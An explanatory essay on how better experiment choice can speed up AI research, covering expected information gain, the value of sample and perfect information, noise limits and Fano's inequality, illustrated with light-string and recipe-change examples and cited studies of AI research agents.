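# How much better experiment choice can speed up AI research: optimal design, the value of information and their limits

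## Why the value of each experiment has a limit

Experimental design is the study of how to choose experiments so that researchers learn as much as possible from the resources they use. In AI research, an experiment is usually a run, in which someone trains a model with a change to the method and compares its score with the old method's. Runs use computing power, or compute. A laboratory divides its compute among the final training of its products, serving its users, and runs. The share for runs is its experiment compute.

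A laboratory that cannot buy more experiment compute can still progress faster by choosing its runs better, but only up to a limit. It cannot learn more from a run than it had left to learn, and chance variation in the results obscures part of what it could have learned. A result is also useful only if it changes a decision, so it cannot be worth more than the difference in value between what the laboratory would have done anyway and the best thing it could have done. More skilful experimenters get closer to these limits. How far below them people work today is an empirical question, and the people who do the work disagree enormously about it.

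Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) shows the disagreement in interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine their company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, while compute grew only as fast as before. Most said the main remaining obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. They then guessed how much the experimental part of a project would speed up if experiments were better designed. One said 15% and another 10% to 15%. A third said only that the boost would be smaller than the one from getting rid of every bug. The other two said 2 to 4 times and 2 to 5 times.

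The interviews cannot settle the size of the effect, because they covered only five people, found through the interviewers' own contacts, who were guessing about a hypothetical. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. One argued that noisy data limit how good anyone can get at picking experiments, that many people already pick well, and that past experiments give only limited guidance about future ones. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which a few experiments account for most of the total value, so a better chooser could run mostly valuable ones. These views are compatible, because those few experiments may still be very hard to recognise before anyone has run them.

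### Why the choice of run has become the scarce decision

Laboratories have since begun to get the surplus of labour that the interviewees imagined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter that month was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents cannot account for all of the increase, because the company's compute also grew a lot. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

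Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar situation at a rival company. Writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, but they still use compute, so the question becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?" An agent can propose or modify a training program quickly, but running the program can take hours or days on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, conclude that research progress depends mainly on deciding which candidates deserve the compute. *AIM* (2026), a paper on managing the ideas that research agents produce, similarly reports that most of the resources go to getting reliable evidence about ideas rather than to producing them.

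The experimenter still matters. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how researchers and compute depend on each other. Researchers need compute to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and without researchers there would be no experiments worth the compute.

Better reasoning can reduce the number of measurements a laboratory needs, but not to zero, at least while outcomes stay this hard to predict. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) accepts that capable agents should make experiments easier to choose, but argues that a measurement nobody has made is unavailable to a model, however well it reasons. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is writing mostly about physical science, which relies on instruments such as beamlines and telescopes, and contrasts it with mathematics, where ideas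 can be proposed and checked entirely inside a computer. AI research falls between the two. It needs no beamline, but a large training run is still a measurement, because nobody can yet reliably work out its result without doing it.

### Choosing, knowing and reading

One researcher whom Forethought interviewed complained that "deciding what experiments to run" can mean several things. The phrase is indeed ambiguous, which probably explains some of the spread in the guesses. Skill can improve the choice of experiment, the knowledge behind that choice, and the interpretation of the result.

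A household example shows the difference between choosing a run, having knowledge and reading a result. A string of eight decorative lights, wired one after another, has gone dark because one bulb has failed. The owner has a tester that shows whether power reaches a given point on the wire. Testing at the midpoint is a good choice of run because it rules out half the bulbs. Remembering that the third bulb flickered last winter is knowledge, and it requires no test. Noticing that the tester's battery is low, and therefore distrusting a faint signal, is good reading of a result.

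AI researchers often call much of this research taste, and some forecasts of AI progress use it as an input. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Choosing a problem is a larger matter than choosing a run, and their benchmark leaves it out. The benchmark fixes the problem in advance and gives the coding to a separate agent, so only experiment design and interpretation vary.

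Interpreting experiments and choosing the next one are separate abilities in practice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave AI agents everything on file up to the moment of decision and asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it when choosing. However, the grading is based on what each laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the best option, so some of the agents' wrong answers may have been reasonable.

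Something similar happened in the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents had no trouble spending hundreds of GPU hours on real experiments, but they committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. They did so even though the researchers had seen the problem in trial runs and had told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring first.

The three abilities have different limits because each saves runs in a different way. Knowledge narrows the problem before the first run starts. Good choice gets more information from the next run, up to the most that the available tests can provide. Good reading of the results gets more information from data the laboratory already has, until the experimenter has extracted everything in it.

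### The basic vocabulary

The hypothesis space is the set of possible answers the experimenter is trying to tell apart, which in the string of lights is the eight bulbs. The prior is the probability the experimenter gives each answer before a test. With no evidence yet, it is one in eight for every bulb. If a test then shows power at the midpoint, the fault must be in the last four bulbs. The probability falls to zero for each of the first four and rises to one in four for each of the others. These revised probabilities are the posterior.

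Information theory measures how much uncertainty is left, in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For hypotheses with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If each of eight bulbs is equally likely to be the faulty one, the entropy is 3 bits. The midpoint test always reduces it to 2 bits, so it reveals 1 bit. Swapping a single bulb for a new one reveals only 0.54 bits on average, because seven times in eight the string stays dark, as the owner expected.

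A test with two possible outcomes can reveal at most one bit on average, so finding the dead bulb in a string of eight takes at least three tests on average, however skilled the tester. Swapping bulbs one at a time takes about 4.4, so the best possible choice of tests is only about one and a half times as efficient. On a string of 1,024 lights, the best choice takes 10 tests and swapping one at a time takes about 512, a difference of roughly fifty times. The tester is equally skilled in both cases, so the larger gain comes from the problem.

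Prior knowledge can matter as much as clever testing. If the owner remembers the flicker and gives the third bulb a 90% chance of being faulty, with the rest sharing the other 10%, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.75 before any test. The right first test is then to swap the third bulb, which would have been a poor choice without that memory.

The owner who halves the string is also using adaptive design, which means choosing each test after seeing the results of the earlier ones. If the owner had to fix all the test points in advance, they would need seven, one between each pair of neighbouring bulbs, to be sure of finding the fault. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that used adaptive design in the 2000s to study the functions of yeast genes. Adam held a set of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them,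 ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis.

The tests so far have been reliable, but most measurements in AI research are not. As an analogy, one route to work is on average two minutes faster than another, but the time on either route varies from day to day with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of five minutes. The two minutes are the gap, written Δ, and the five minutes are the noise, written σ. A single trip on each route is very weak evidence about which is faster. If the standard deviation were only ten seconds, one trip on each would be enough. The difficulty of telling which route is faster depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise.

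In machine learning the noise comes from things like a model's random starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. A number called the random seed fixes these, so the same run with a different seed gives a slightly different score. When Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of candidate programs to test how well an AI system could pick the better of two, they threw out every pair whose scores differed by less than 0.01 on a normalised scale, because noise could have decided which program scored higher.

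The last term is the hit rate, the share of candidate ideas that would help if someone tried them. If one in every hundred unsolicited manuscripts is worth publishing, a publisher's hit rate is 1%, and its readers spend nearly all their time on bad manuscripts. If the readers also make mistakes, many of the manuscripts they mark as promising will be bad too.

### What a limit is relative to

The limit on the gain from better experiments depends on the hypothesis space, the prior, the noise level and the experimenter used for comparison. On the string of 1,024 lights, for example, the best possible tester is about fifty times as efficient as someone who swaps bulbs one by one, but no better than an electrician who already halves the string each time. A claim that some AI system could be "ten times better at experiments" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies all four conditions.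 Jaffe and Sherburn state similar conditions for their own measure, the compute multiplier, which holds only for a particular set of tasks, a compute budget, a fixed coding agent and the skill of the human experts they recruited.

The most doubtful assumption is that the hypothesis space includes the right explanation. If the fuse in the plug has blown, no part of the string gets power, and the halving method will wrongly identify the first bulb as the fault. DeBardeleben worries about the same problem in research programmes, where every project can look plausible while all of them rest on one mistaken assumption, and recommends keeping some capacity for experiments that could expose it. More thinking does not always widen the space. DeBardeleben cites a study of an idea-generating system that ran for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it kept producing new concepts, but they no longer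 took it further from its starting point. A limit calculated for a fixed list of ideas has to be recalculated when an experimenter thinks of something that was not on the list.

### A laboratory with a thousand ideas

In a simple example, a laboratory wants to improve its training recipe, meaning the data, settings and procedures it uses to train a model. It measures the result by the loss, a score for the model's prediction errors, where lower is better. Its staff and their agents have listed 1,000 possible changes to the recipe, such as a different learning rate or a stricter data filter. Ten of the changes would each lower the loss by 0.01, and the other 990 would have no effect. The laboratory knows these totals but not which changes work, so its prior for each is 1%, the same as the hit rate.

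When the laboratory repeats a run with a new random seed, the loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the noise is as large as the gap. In the simplest plan, the laboratory tests each change with one run and compares the loss with that of the unchanged recipe, the baseline. It has run the baseline so often that it knows the average loss almost exactly. Even so, a useless change will look at least as good as a typical useful one about one time in six.

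In a real list, some changes do harm, some help only in combination with others, and a good researcher would rarely think all 1,000 equally promising. But with the simplified list, we can calculate how well the best possible experimenter could do and compare that with testing every change once, which takes 1,000 runs. The laboratory could also repeat runs with unclear results, put several changes into a single run, try everything on a small model first, or ask an expert to cross out half the list before the first run.

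## Working out what an experiment is worth before running it

The laboratory with 1,000 ideas needs a way to score a run in advance so that it can choose among its possible plans. Statisticians have two standard scores, which measure how much the experimenter should expect to learn from the run and how much they should expect it to improve their next decision.

### Two measures and where they came from

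Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wrote for experimenters who want "to gain knowledge about the world" and have no particular decision to make. The measure builds on Claude Shannon's information theory, which also supplied the entropy formula for the string of lights. The experimenter takes the entropy before the run and subtracts the entropy they expect to have left after it. The difference is the expected information gain of the run *e*:

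EIG(*e*) = *H*(prior) − E[*H*(posterior after result *y*)]

E stands for an average over the possible results, each weighted by the probability the experimenter gives it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

EIG(*e*) = E[log₂ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *e*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | *e*)]

Here *θ* is the unknown quantity. The first term is large when someone who knew *θ* could predict the result, and the second is small when the experimenter, who doesn't know *θ*, could predict it too. A coin toss scores zero because knowing *θ* wouldn't help predict it. A run whose result everyone already knows also scores zero.

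The other measure comes from business decisions. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked within a Harvard Business School research programme that aimed to "enable business administrators to make wiser decisions". The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea further in 1966 under the name information value theory. A manager can take various actions *a*, and each has a payoff *U*(*a*, *θ*) that depends on the unknown *θ*. Without an experiment, the manager takes the action with the best average payoff. With one, they can wait for the result and then choose. The gain from waiting is the value of sample information, where "sample" means an ordinary, imperfect experiment:

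EVSI(*e*) = E[ max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*, *θ*) | *y*] ] − max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

If the experiment revealed *θ* exactly, the gain would be the value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[ max*ₐ* *U*(*a*, *θ*) ] − max*ₐ* E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)]

EVSI cannot exceed EVPI. After any result *y*, the manager must choose one action for every *θ* that is still possible. On average, that action cannot do better than the best action for each *θ*, so max*ₐ* E[*U* | *y*] ≤ E[max*ₐ* *U* | *y*]. Averaging over *y* then gives EVSI ≤ EVPI. EVSI also can't be negative, because the manager can ignore the result.

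The inequality holds for any run or series of runs and any experimenter. EVPI is also much easier to calculate than EVSI, so it makes a good first check. If a run costs more than perfect information would be worth, there is no need to calculate its EVSI.

The measure people use depends largely on their field. Loredo notes in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* that decision theory is more prominent in econometrics and biometrics, where decisions have obvious costs and benefits, than in the physical sciences, where researchers mostly want to report what the data imply. AI laboratories do both kinds of work. They make practical decisions, such as whether a change goes into the training recipe, and they also try to find out why a change helps, which is closer to what physicists do.

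### Adopting a change or leaving it out

Suppose a laboratory is considering one change to its recipe. Let *θ* be the amount by which the change would lower the loss, so a negative *θ* means the change would raise it. The laboratory's prior for *θ* is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*. The laboratory gains *θ* if it adopts the change and nothing if it doesn't. Before any run, both choices are worth zero on average.

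With perfect information, the laboratory would adopt the change exactly when *θ* is positive. Its average gain over the bell curve, counting negative values of *θ* as zero, would be *τ*/√(2π), or about 0.399*τ*. If *τ* is 0.01, perfect information is worth an average reduction in loss of about 0.004.

A real run has noise σ, so the laboratory should not take its result at face value. When σ equals *τ*, Bayes' rule (the formula for turning a prior into a posterior) tells it to believe half of whatever improvement it measures. What matters for the value of the run is how far it could move the laboratory's estimate. Seen from before the runs, the estimate after *n* of them is itself uncertain, with standard deviation

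*s* = *τ* √( *nτ*² / (*nτ*² + σ²) )

and the runs are worth 0.399*s*. One run with σ = *τ* gives *s* = 0.707*τ* and a value of 0.282*τ*, which is 71% of the ceiling. Four runs reach 89%.

So if the laboratory already does one run like this for each decision, even a perfect experimenter with unlimited runs could improve the value of these decisions by a factor of at most 1.41.

### Why a small first experiment can be worth almost nothing

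The prior mean of zero made the example unusually favourable, because the laboratory was exactly undecided and any evidence at all could tip it. Suppose instead that it expects the change to raise the loss by *τ*, so the prior mean *μ* is −*τ*. By default it leaves the change out, and a run is useful only if the result is good enough to reverse that. The value of the runs is now

*s* [ *φ*(*z*) − *z* Φ(−*z*) ], with *z* = |*μ*| / *s*

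where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ(−*z*) is the area under it to the left of −*z*. Perfect information is worth 0.083*τ*, about a fifth of what it was worth before. The larger change is in how the value builds up. The table uses noisier runs, with σ = 3*τ*, and gives the value as a share of the ceiling for each prior.

| Runs | Information gain (bits) | Share of ceiling, prior mean 0 | Share of ceiling, prior mean −*τ* |
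|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 55% | 9% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 71% | 30% |
| 36 | 1.16 | 89% | 71% |

The first run is the most valuable for the undecided laboratory. A single run is worth almost nothing to the sceptical laboratory, but nine runs together are worth about 370 times as much.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this effect in 1984, showing that, under certain conditions, the first tiny amount of information has no value, so returns must increase over some range. Their proof assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many results. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) gives conditions that produce the same effect in a more general setting. Returns do diminish in some decision problems, but *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*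 (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) notes that proving this requires restrictions on the problem.

Whitmeyer (2024) explains the reason in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. With a finite list of actions, each action is best over a range of beliefs. If the decision-maker starts well inside one of these ranges, evidence that barely moves their beliefs won't change their action.

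Whitmeyer also shows that the effect depends on which experiments are available. If the decision-maker can choose the best experiment of each size, with size measured by, for example, the average reduction in entropy, the value rises from the start, with no range of increasing returns. The decision-maker can, for instance, replace a faint signal with a small chance of a decisive one. A 1% chance of learning the whole truth has 1% of the information and 1% of the value of learning it for certain.

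The laboratory with 1,000 ideas can make a similar calculation. Ten of its ideas would each lower the loss by 0.01, and the noise is also 0.01. Suppose that the effects add up, and that each change kept in the recipe adds complexity that is as bad as raising the loss by 0.001. An untested idea is then not worth adopting, because its expected benefit is only 0.0001. Perfect information about the whole list would be worth 0.09.

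If the laboratory tests every idea once, its 1,000 runs are worth about 0.0007, less than 1% of that ceiling. Adopting an idea after a single test makes sense only if the result shows an improvement of at least about 0.029, and even a useful idea does that only 3% of the time. If the laboratory instead picks 250 ideas at random and tests each four times, the same number of runs is worth about 0.006, or eight times as much, even though the other 750 ideas are never tested.

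Frazier and Powell (2010) found the same thing for the problem of picking the best of many alternatives in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements equally. They also found that returns do diminish once each alternative has been measured enough times.

The factor of eight comes from better choice of experiments, with no extra compute or knowledge. But testing everything once is a weak baseline. Most competent researchers would repeat a promising experiment before acting on the result, so they already get some of this gain.

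### When bits and decisions disagree

The information column of the table is the same for both priors because expected information gain depends here on the spread of the prior and the noise, not on how close the laboratory is to changing its mind. The two measures can therefore rank runs in opposite orders.

Suppose the laboratory can do only one run, with noise 0.01, to test either change A or change B. It expects A to leave the loss unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.01. B is a radical redesign that it expects to raise the loss by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A run on B would provide 1.16 bits of information and a run on A only 0.5, because the laboratory is much less sure of B's effect than of A's. But the laboratory is already almost certain that B is bad, so a run is very unlikely to change its decision to reject B. The run on A is worth an expected 0.0028 reduction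 in loss, and the run on B about 0.000002, over a thousand times less.

An experimenter can reduce the conflict by seeking information about the quantity the decision depends on. Rainforth and colleagues note that *θ* can be almost any quantity of interest, such as which option is best, and not only a model parameter. If the laboratory asks only whether each change would help at all, it has one bit to learn about A and roughly 0.015 bits about B, so A ranks first on both measures.

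B may still be worth running, for example if finding out how badly the redesign fails would help researchers design a better one. The value calculation would then be incomplete, because it left out a later decision that the result would affect. This is a weakness of using the value of information to guide research, where people often can't list the later decisions.

### The procedure, step by step

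Researchers usually choose many runs, one after another, and use the scores in a loop:

1. List the candidate runs and the hypotheses. For each pair, write down how likely each result would be.
2. Score every candidate by its expected information gain or its value of information.
3. Divide each score by the run's cost in compute.
4. Do the run with the highest ratio and update the probabilities. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round.
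5. Decide whether to stop. If not, go back to the scoring.

The first step needs a prior. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) lists four sources for one when experiments are expensive: earlier experiments, the research literature, expert judgement and computer simulations. For the cost step, suppose a full run would reveal 0.5 bits for 100 GPU-hours and a proxy run 0.2 bits for 10 GPU-hours. The experimenter would run the proxy first because it reveals four times as much per GPU-hour. If value and compute are in the same units, such as money, the experimenter can subtract the cost instead of dividing by it, as Loredo does.

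The adopt-or-not example shows why the scores have to be recalculated after each result. With a prior mean of zero and σ = *τ*, a first run that shows no improvement leaves the laboratory undecided, and a second run is worth 0.163*τ*. If the first run instead shows an improvement of 2*τ*, the laboratory expects a gain of *τ*, and the same second run is worth only about 0.001*τ*, or about 170 times less.

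The knowledge gradient, as Powell and Ryzhov call it, is a version of this score for choosing among several options. It is the amount by which one more run is expected to raise the highest estimate. The formula is the same as in the adopt-or-not example, with *μ* replaced by the distance between an option's estimate and the best estimate among the other options. When the options share ingredients, one run can also provide information about untested options. Powell and Ryzhov report that Peter Frazier and Diana Negoescu used this to sort through 87,000 possible drug combinations with a few hundred experiments.

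Many people stop experimenting once they reach a fixed threshold, such as a set amount of information gained. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, show how this can fail, using three simulated series of experiments with the same threshold for reward (information gained minus cost). One series crossed the threshold after its first experiment and missed larger rewards later. Another never reached it and continued past its best stopping point. The third stopped near its best point, but only by luck. They prove that, for a given way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop when the reward for stopping now is at least as large as the expected reward for continuing.

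### Looking one step ahead or planning everything

The loop above can reject a worthwhile series of runs if it scores each run as though it were the last. Suppose each of the sceptical laboratory's noisy runs costs the equivalent of 0.0005*τ*. The first run alone is worth only 0.00007*τ*, so an experimenter who looks only one step ahead does not start. But nine runs together cost 0.0045*τ* and are worth 0.025*τ*.

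The complete solution is to plan a policy, a rule that specifies, for every possible history of results, which run to do next or whether to stop. One can in principle find the best policy by working backwards from the final run, but the number of histories grows too fast for this to be practical. With ten candidate runs, two possible results each and a budget of five runs, there are already 3.2 million histories.

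Cheng and Huan therefore train a policy on simulated experiments. Early in training, the policy chooses experiments badly, so continuing seems to have little value. The policy then learns to stop early and never learns what good experiments could achieve. To address this, they make the policy continue at first and gradually let it decide when to stop. Their gains over simpler methods were largest in problems where earlier experiments strongly affect what later ones can achieve.

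For a list of separate changes to a training recipe, the sceptical laboratory can solve its problem with much less work than full planning takes. It can score a block of nine repeats as a single experiment, and the block is then clearly worth running. Full planning probably matters more when one run creates the starting point for the next, as when a laboratory builds each new recipe on the last one.

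### Where the calculation goes wrong

The first difficulty is calculating the expected information gain. Most realistic models have no formula for it, so experimenters estimate it by simulation. They simulate many possible results, then run a second set of simulations for each one to estimate how surprising it would be. Rainforth and colleagues report that the basic version of this method is biased and that its error shrinks slowly. Making the typical error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. Newer methods remove the bias.

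For AI research, the computation these simulations need is probably the least of the difficulties. They use a statistical model of the training runs, which usually takes far less computation than the runs themselves. If a run takes days on many GPUs, spending an hour on choosing it adds little to the total time.

A wrong model is more serious, and more computation doesn't fix it. The experimenter uses the model twice, to predict the results and to interpret them, so an error affects both. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn that expected information gain can then favour experiments that look highly informative under the model but aren't. For example, the midpoint test on a string of lights with a blown fuse has an expected gain of one bit under the model but reveals nothing about the bulbs.

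Abdulsamad and colleagues propose planning for the worst case, in which an opponent can alter the true process within a set distance of the experimenter's model. They choose the experiments that would still be most informative. This leads to a more cautious update, which raises the likelihood of each result to a power *α* between 0 and 1. With normal noise, setting *α* to one half is equivalent to doubling the assumed variance of every measurement. At *α* = 1 the method is the standard one, and as *α* approaches 0 the estimated value of every experiment approaches zero. The experimenter has to choose *α* before seeing the data, so the method still depends on a judgement about how far to trust the model. It also helps only when the model is fairly close to the truth. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that rules of thumb sometimes work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

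### What choosing from noisy pilots gains

Even a reasonable model needs numerical inputs, which in machine learning often come from pilot runs that use compute and give noisy results. An experiment may then have the highest estimated value only because noise inflated its estimate.

In *ProbeAudit*, Guo (2026) measured what informed choice achieves under these conditions. A program has to identify which of six pipelines was used to train a small model. One pipeline is standard, and the other five have faults such as unscaled inputs or 20% corrupted labels. The program can use eight diagnostic experiments, or probes. Each retrains the model with a deliberate change, such as half the data or added noise, and measures the loss on test data. The program stops when one pipeline reaches 95% probability or it has used eight probes.

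To choose well, the program has to know what each pipeline would do under each probe. There are 48 combinations, so running each with four random seeds takes 192 pilot runs. Guo's main rule for choosing is to pick the probe on which the pipelines' expected results differ most:

*V*(*e*) = Σ *pₕ* (*mₕ* − *m̄*)²

where *pₕ* is the current probability of pipeline *h*, *mₕ* is its average result under the probe and *m̄* is the probability-weighted average of all six. Guo compared this rule with expected information gain and with random choice, using 1,200 diagnoses for each on four standard datasets.

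| Rule for choosing probes | Pilot runs | Probes per diagnosis | Correct | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 384 | 3.88 | 91.1% | 4.0% |
| Largest disagreement | 192 | 2.62 | 91.0% | 5.9% |
| Largest disagreement | 384 | 2.60 | 94.5% | 3.7% |
| Largest disagreement | 768 | 2.57 | 95.8% | 2.4% |
| Expected information gain | 768 | 2.52 | 96.2% | 2.2% |
| Largest disagreement, with extra pilots at every step if the ranking is unclear | 1,890 | 2.57 | 96.6% | 1.8% |

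The fairest comparison is between the two rules that had 384 pilot runs. Informed choice needed 2.60 probes per diagnosis, a third fewer than the 3.88 needed by random choice, and was right more often. Random choice also needed the pilots to interpret its results. A laboratory that ran fresh pilots for every diagnosis would therefore use about 387 runs with informed choice and 388 with random choice. The difference matters only if the laboratory can reuse the same pilots for many diagnoses.

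As the number of pilots rose almost tenfold, the number of probes stayed between 2.5 and 2.6, while accuracy rose by more than five percentage points. This suggests that the pilots helped mainly with interpreting the results, and that even a few were enough to choose reasonable probes.

Guo's larger aim was to check whether a program has good evidence for its choice of probe. The method runs all the pipelines with the same random seeds, so much of the shared noise cancels when they are compared. It then puts error bounds on every probe's score and certifies a choice if the bounds show that the chosen probe's score is within a set tolerance of the best. With 32 seeds per combination and a tolerance of 10%, Guo could certify 48.1% of 1,920 decisions by concentrating the pilots on the closest rivals, and 38.1% by spreading them evenly. None of the certificates was wrong when checked against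 separate data.

The share varied by dataset, from 1 decision in 240 to 239 in 240. Picking the probe with the highest estimated score lost less than 1% of the best possible score on average, so a choice without a certificate was usually still a good one. When several probes are almost equally good, it is hard to prove which is best, but picking the wrong one loses little.

A certificate shows only that a probe ranks first by the chosen score, which may be the wrong score to use. On a dataset with only 200 images of handwritten digits, where some pipelines gave much noisier results than others, the disagreement rule diagnosed 84.3% of cases correctly, compared with 92.3% for expected information gain. The disagreement rule ignores differences in noise, so the probe it scores highest can be less useful for the diagnosis than another. Guo could certify very few choices on this dataset, so the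 figures are mainly evidence that the score was poor, not that certified choices often failed.

The method can also issue certificates when conditions have changed since the pilots. In another test, Guo shifted the average results after the pilots, as might happen if a laboratory updated its software. At the largest shift, all the error bounds were correct in only 7.5% of simulated cases. The method still issued certificates in 170 of 200 cases, and five of them were wrong.

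Guo's last test used a regression task on medical data, with six pipelines, six probes and exactly four probes per diagnosis. One program deliberately chose the probe with the lowest estimated score. With 32 seeds per combination, the disagreement rule was right in 44.2% of 240 diagnoses and expected information gain in 46.7%. Random choice and deliberately bad choice were both right in 39.6%. With 96 seeds, the deliberately bad program did slightly better than the random one. Even the best rule in this test was wrong more than half the time, and deliberately choosing the lowest-scoring probe lowered accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. Chance could explain much of these small differences. Guo's models are also tiny, their faults are artificial, and all the programs follow fixed rules, so the results may not carry over to AI agents working on large models.

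## How much a noisy run can reveal

Information theory sets a limit on how much a run can reveal. The limit depends on how much the result could vary for reasons the experimenter wants to learn about and how much it varies by chance. For the laboratory with 1,000 ideas, this limit explains why testing the ideas one by one is so slow and shows how much faster another plan could be.

### The ceiling on a single result

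Suppose a run returns one number, such as the final loss. This number is a signal, the value the run would return without chance variation, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let *S* be the variance of the experimenter's prior for the signal.

The run's expected information gain is the entropy of its result, minus the entropy the result would have for someone who already knew the signal. For that person only the noise is uncertain, and a bell curve with variance σ² has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²). The result itself has variance *S* + σ². No distribution with a given variance has more entropy than a bell curve, so the result's entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πe(*S* + σ²)). Subtracting one from the other gives

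information ≤ ½ log₂(1 + *S*/σ²)

Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a noisy communication line. The hypotheses affect the result only through the signal, so the formula gives an upper limit on what the run can reveal about them. The run reaches this limit if the prior for the signal is also a bell curve.

*Information-Dense Synthesis for Molecular Discovery* (Jakobsen and Weinstein, 2026) combines this ceiling with a second one, the entropy of the signal itself, and the lower of the two applies. If the signal can take only two values, a run reveals at most one bit, even without noise.

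### From missing bits to mistakes

If there are *M* equally likely hypotheses, the experimenter needs log₂ *M* bits to be sure which one is right. Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, turns a shortage of bits into a minimum error rate:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *M*

Here *I* is the information from all the runs together. If the experimenter makes a guess after the runs, learning whether it is right provides at most one bit. At most log₂ *M* bits of uncertainty then remain if the guess was wrong, and none if it was right. The uncertainty left after the runs, log₂ *M* − *I*, is therefore at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ *M*, and rearranging gives the inequality.

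On the string of 1,024 lights, an owner who makes only four tests gets at most 4 of the 10 bits, so by Fano's inequality they will name the wrong bulb at least half the time. The actual error rate is 98%, because four halvings leave 64 bulbs to guess among. Fano's inequality is often this loose. It gives only a minimum error rate, so it can show that a plan will fail but not that one will work.

The inequality holds for every method of analysis, so a more intelligent analyst with the same prior and data faces the same limit. Wainwright derives limits of this kind in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, for a problem very like the laboratory's, which is to find the few variables that matter from noisy combinations of many. His limits apply however much computing power the analyst has.

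Separate runs can together reveal at most the sum of what each could reveal. Scarlett and Cevher show that this holds even when the experimenter chooses each run after seeing earlier results. They warn, though, that those results change the probabilities, so an upper limit calculated from the original prior may be too low for later runs.

### Testing one change at a time

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten helpful changes among the 1,000, so identifying all ten takes 77.8 bits of information.

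When the laboratory tests a single change, the signal is 0.01 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01², which is 0.0099 times the variance of the noise. The test can therefore reveal at most ½ log₂(1.0099), or 0.0071 bits, and the true figure is only slightly lower. It reveals so little mainly because the change is 99% likely to have no effect, so even a test with no noise would reveal only 0.081 bits.

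Testing every change once gives at most 7.1 bits of information, so by Fano's inequality the laboratory will name the wrong set of useful changes at least 90% of the time. In practice it will almost certainly name the wrong set, because a few of the 990 useless changes will look better by luck than most of the useful ones. If the laboratory plans all its single-change runs in advance, it needs at least 10,949 of them.

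An adaptive laboratory can do better by concentrating on changes that have already looked promising. Testing a change is most informative when the probability that it helps has risen to one half. The signal's variance is then a quarter of the noise variance, and a run can reveal at most 0.161 bits. Even if every run were that informative, the laboratory would need at least 484 runs.

The laboratory could not finish in 484 runs, because it would first have to find changes with a probability near one half. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (Castro, 2014) gives a more realistic limit for adaptive testing of one item at a time. Rescaled to the laboratory's numbers, Castro's threshold for identifying all the helpful changes is roughly 4,600 runs. The result is for large problems, so it is only a rough guide when there are ten changes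 to find.

Castro also considers the much easier question of whether the list contains ten helpful changes or none. The answer is worth at most one bit, because there are only two possibilities. But the laboratory needs at least 461 single-change runs to keep the chances of a false alarm and of a miss from adding up to more than 5%. Counting bits can therefore badly understate the number of runs needed.

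### Combining changes in one run

A single run can answer that easier question if the effects add up. The laboratory switches on all 1,000 changes at once. If ten of them help, the loss falls by 0.1, which is ten times the noise.

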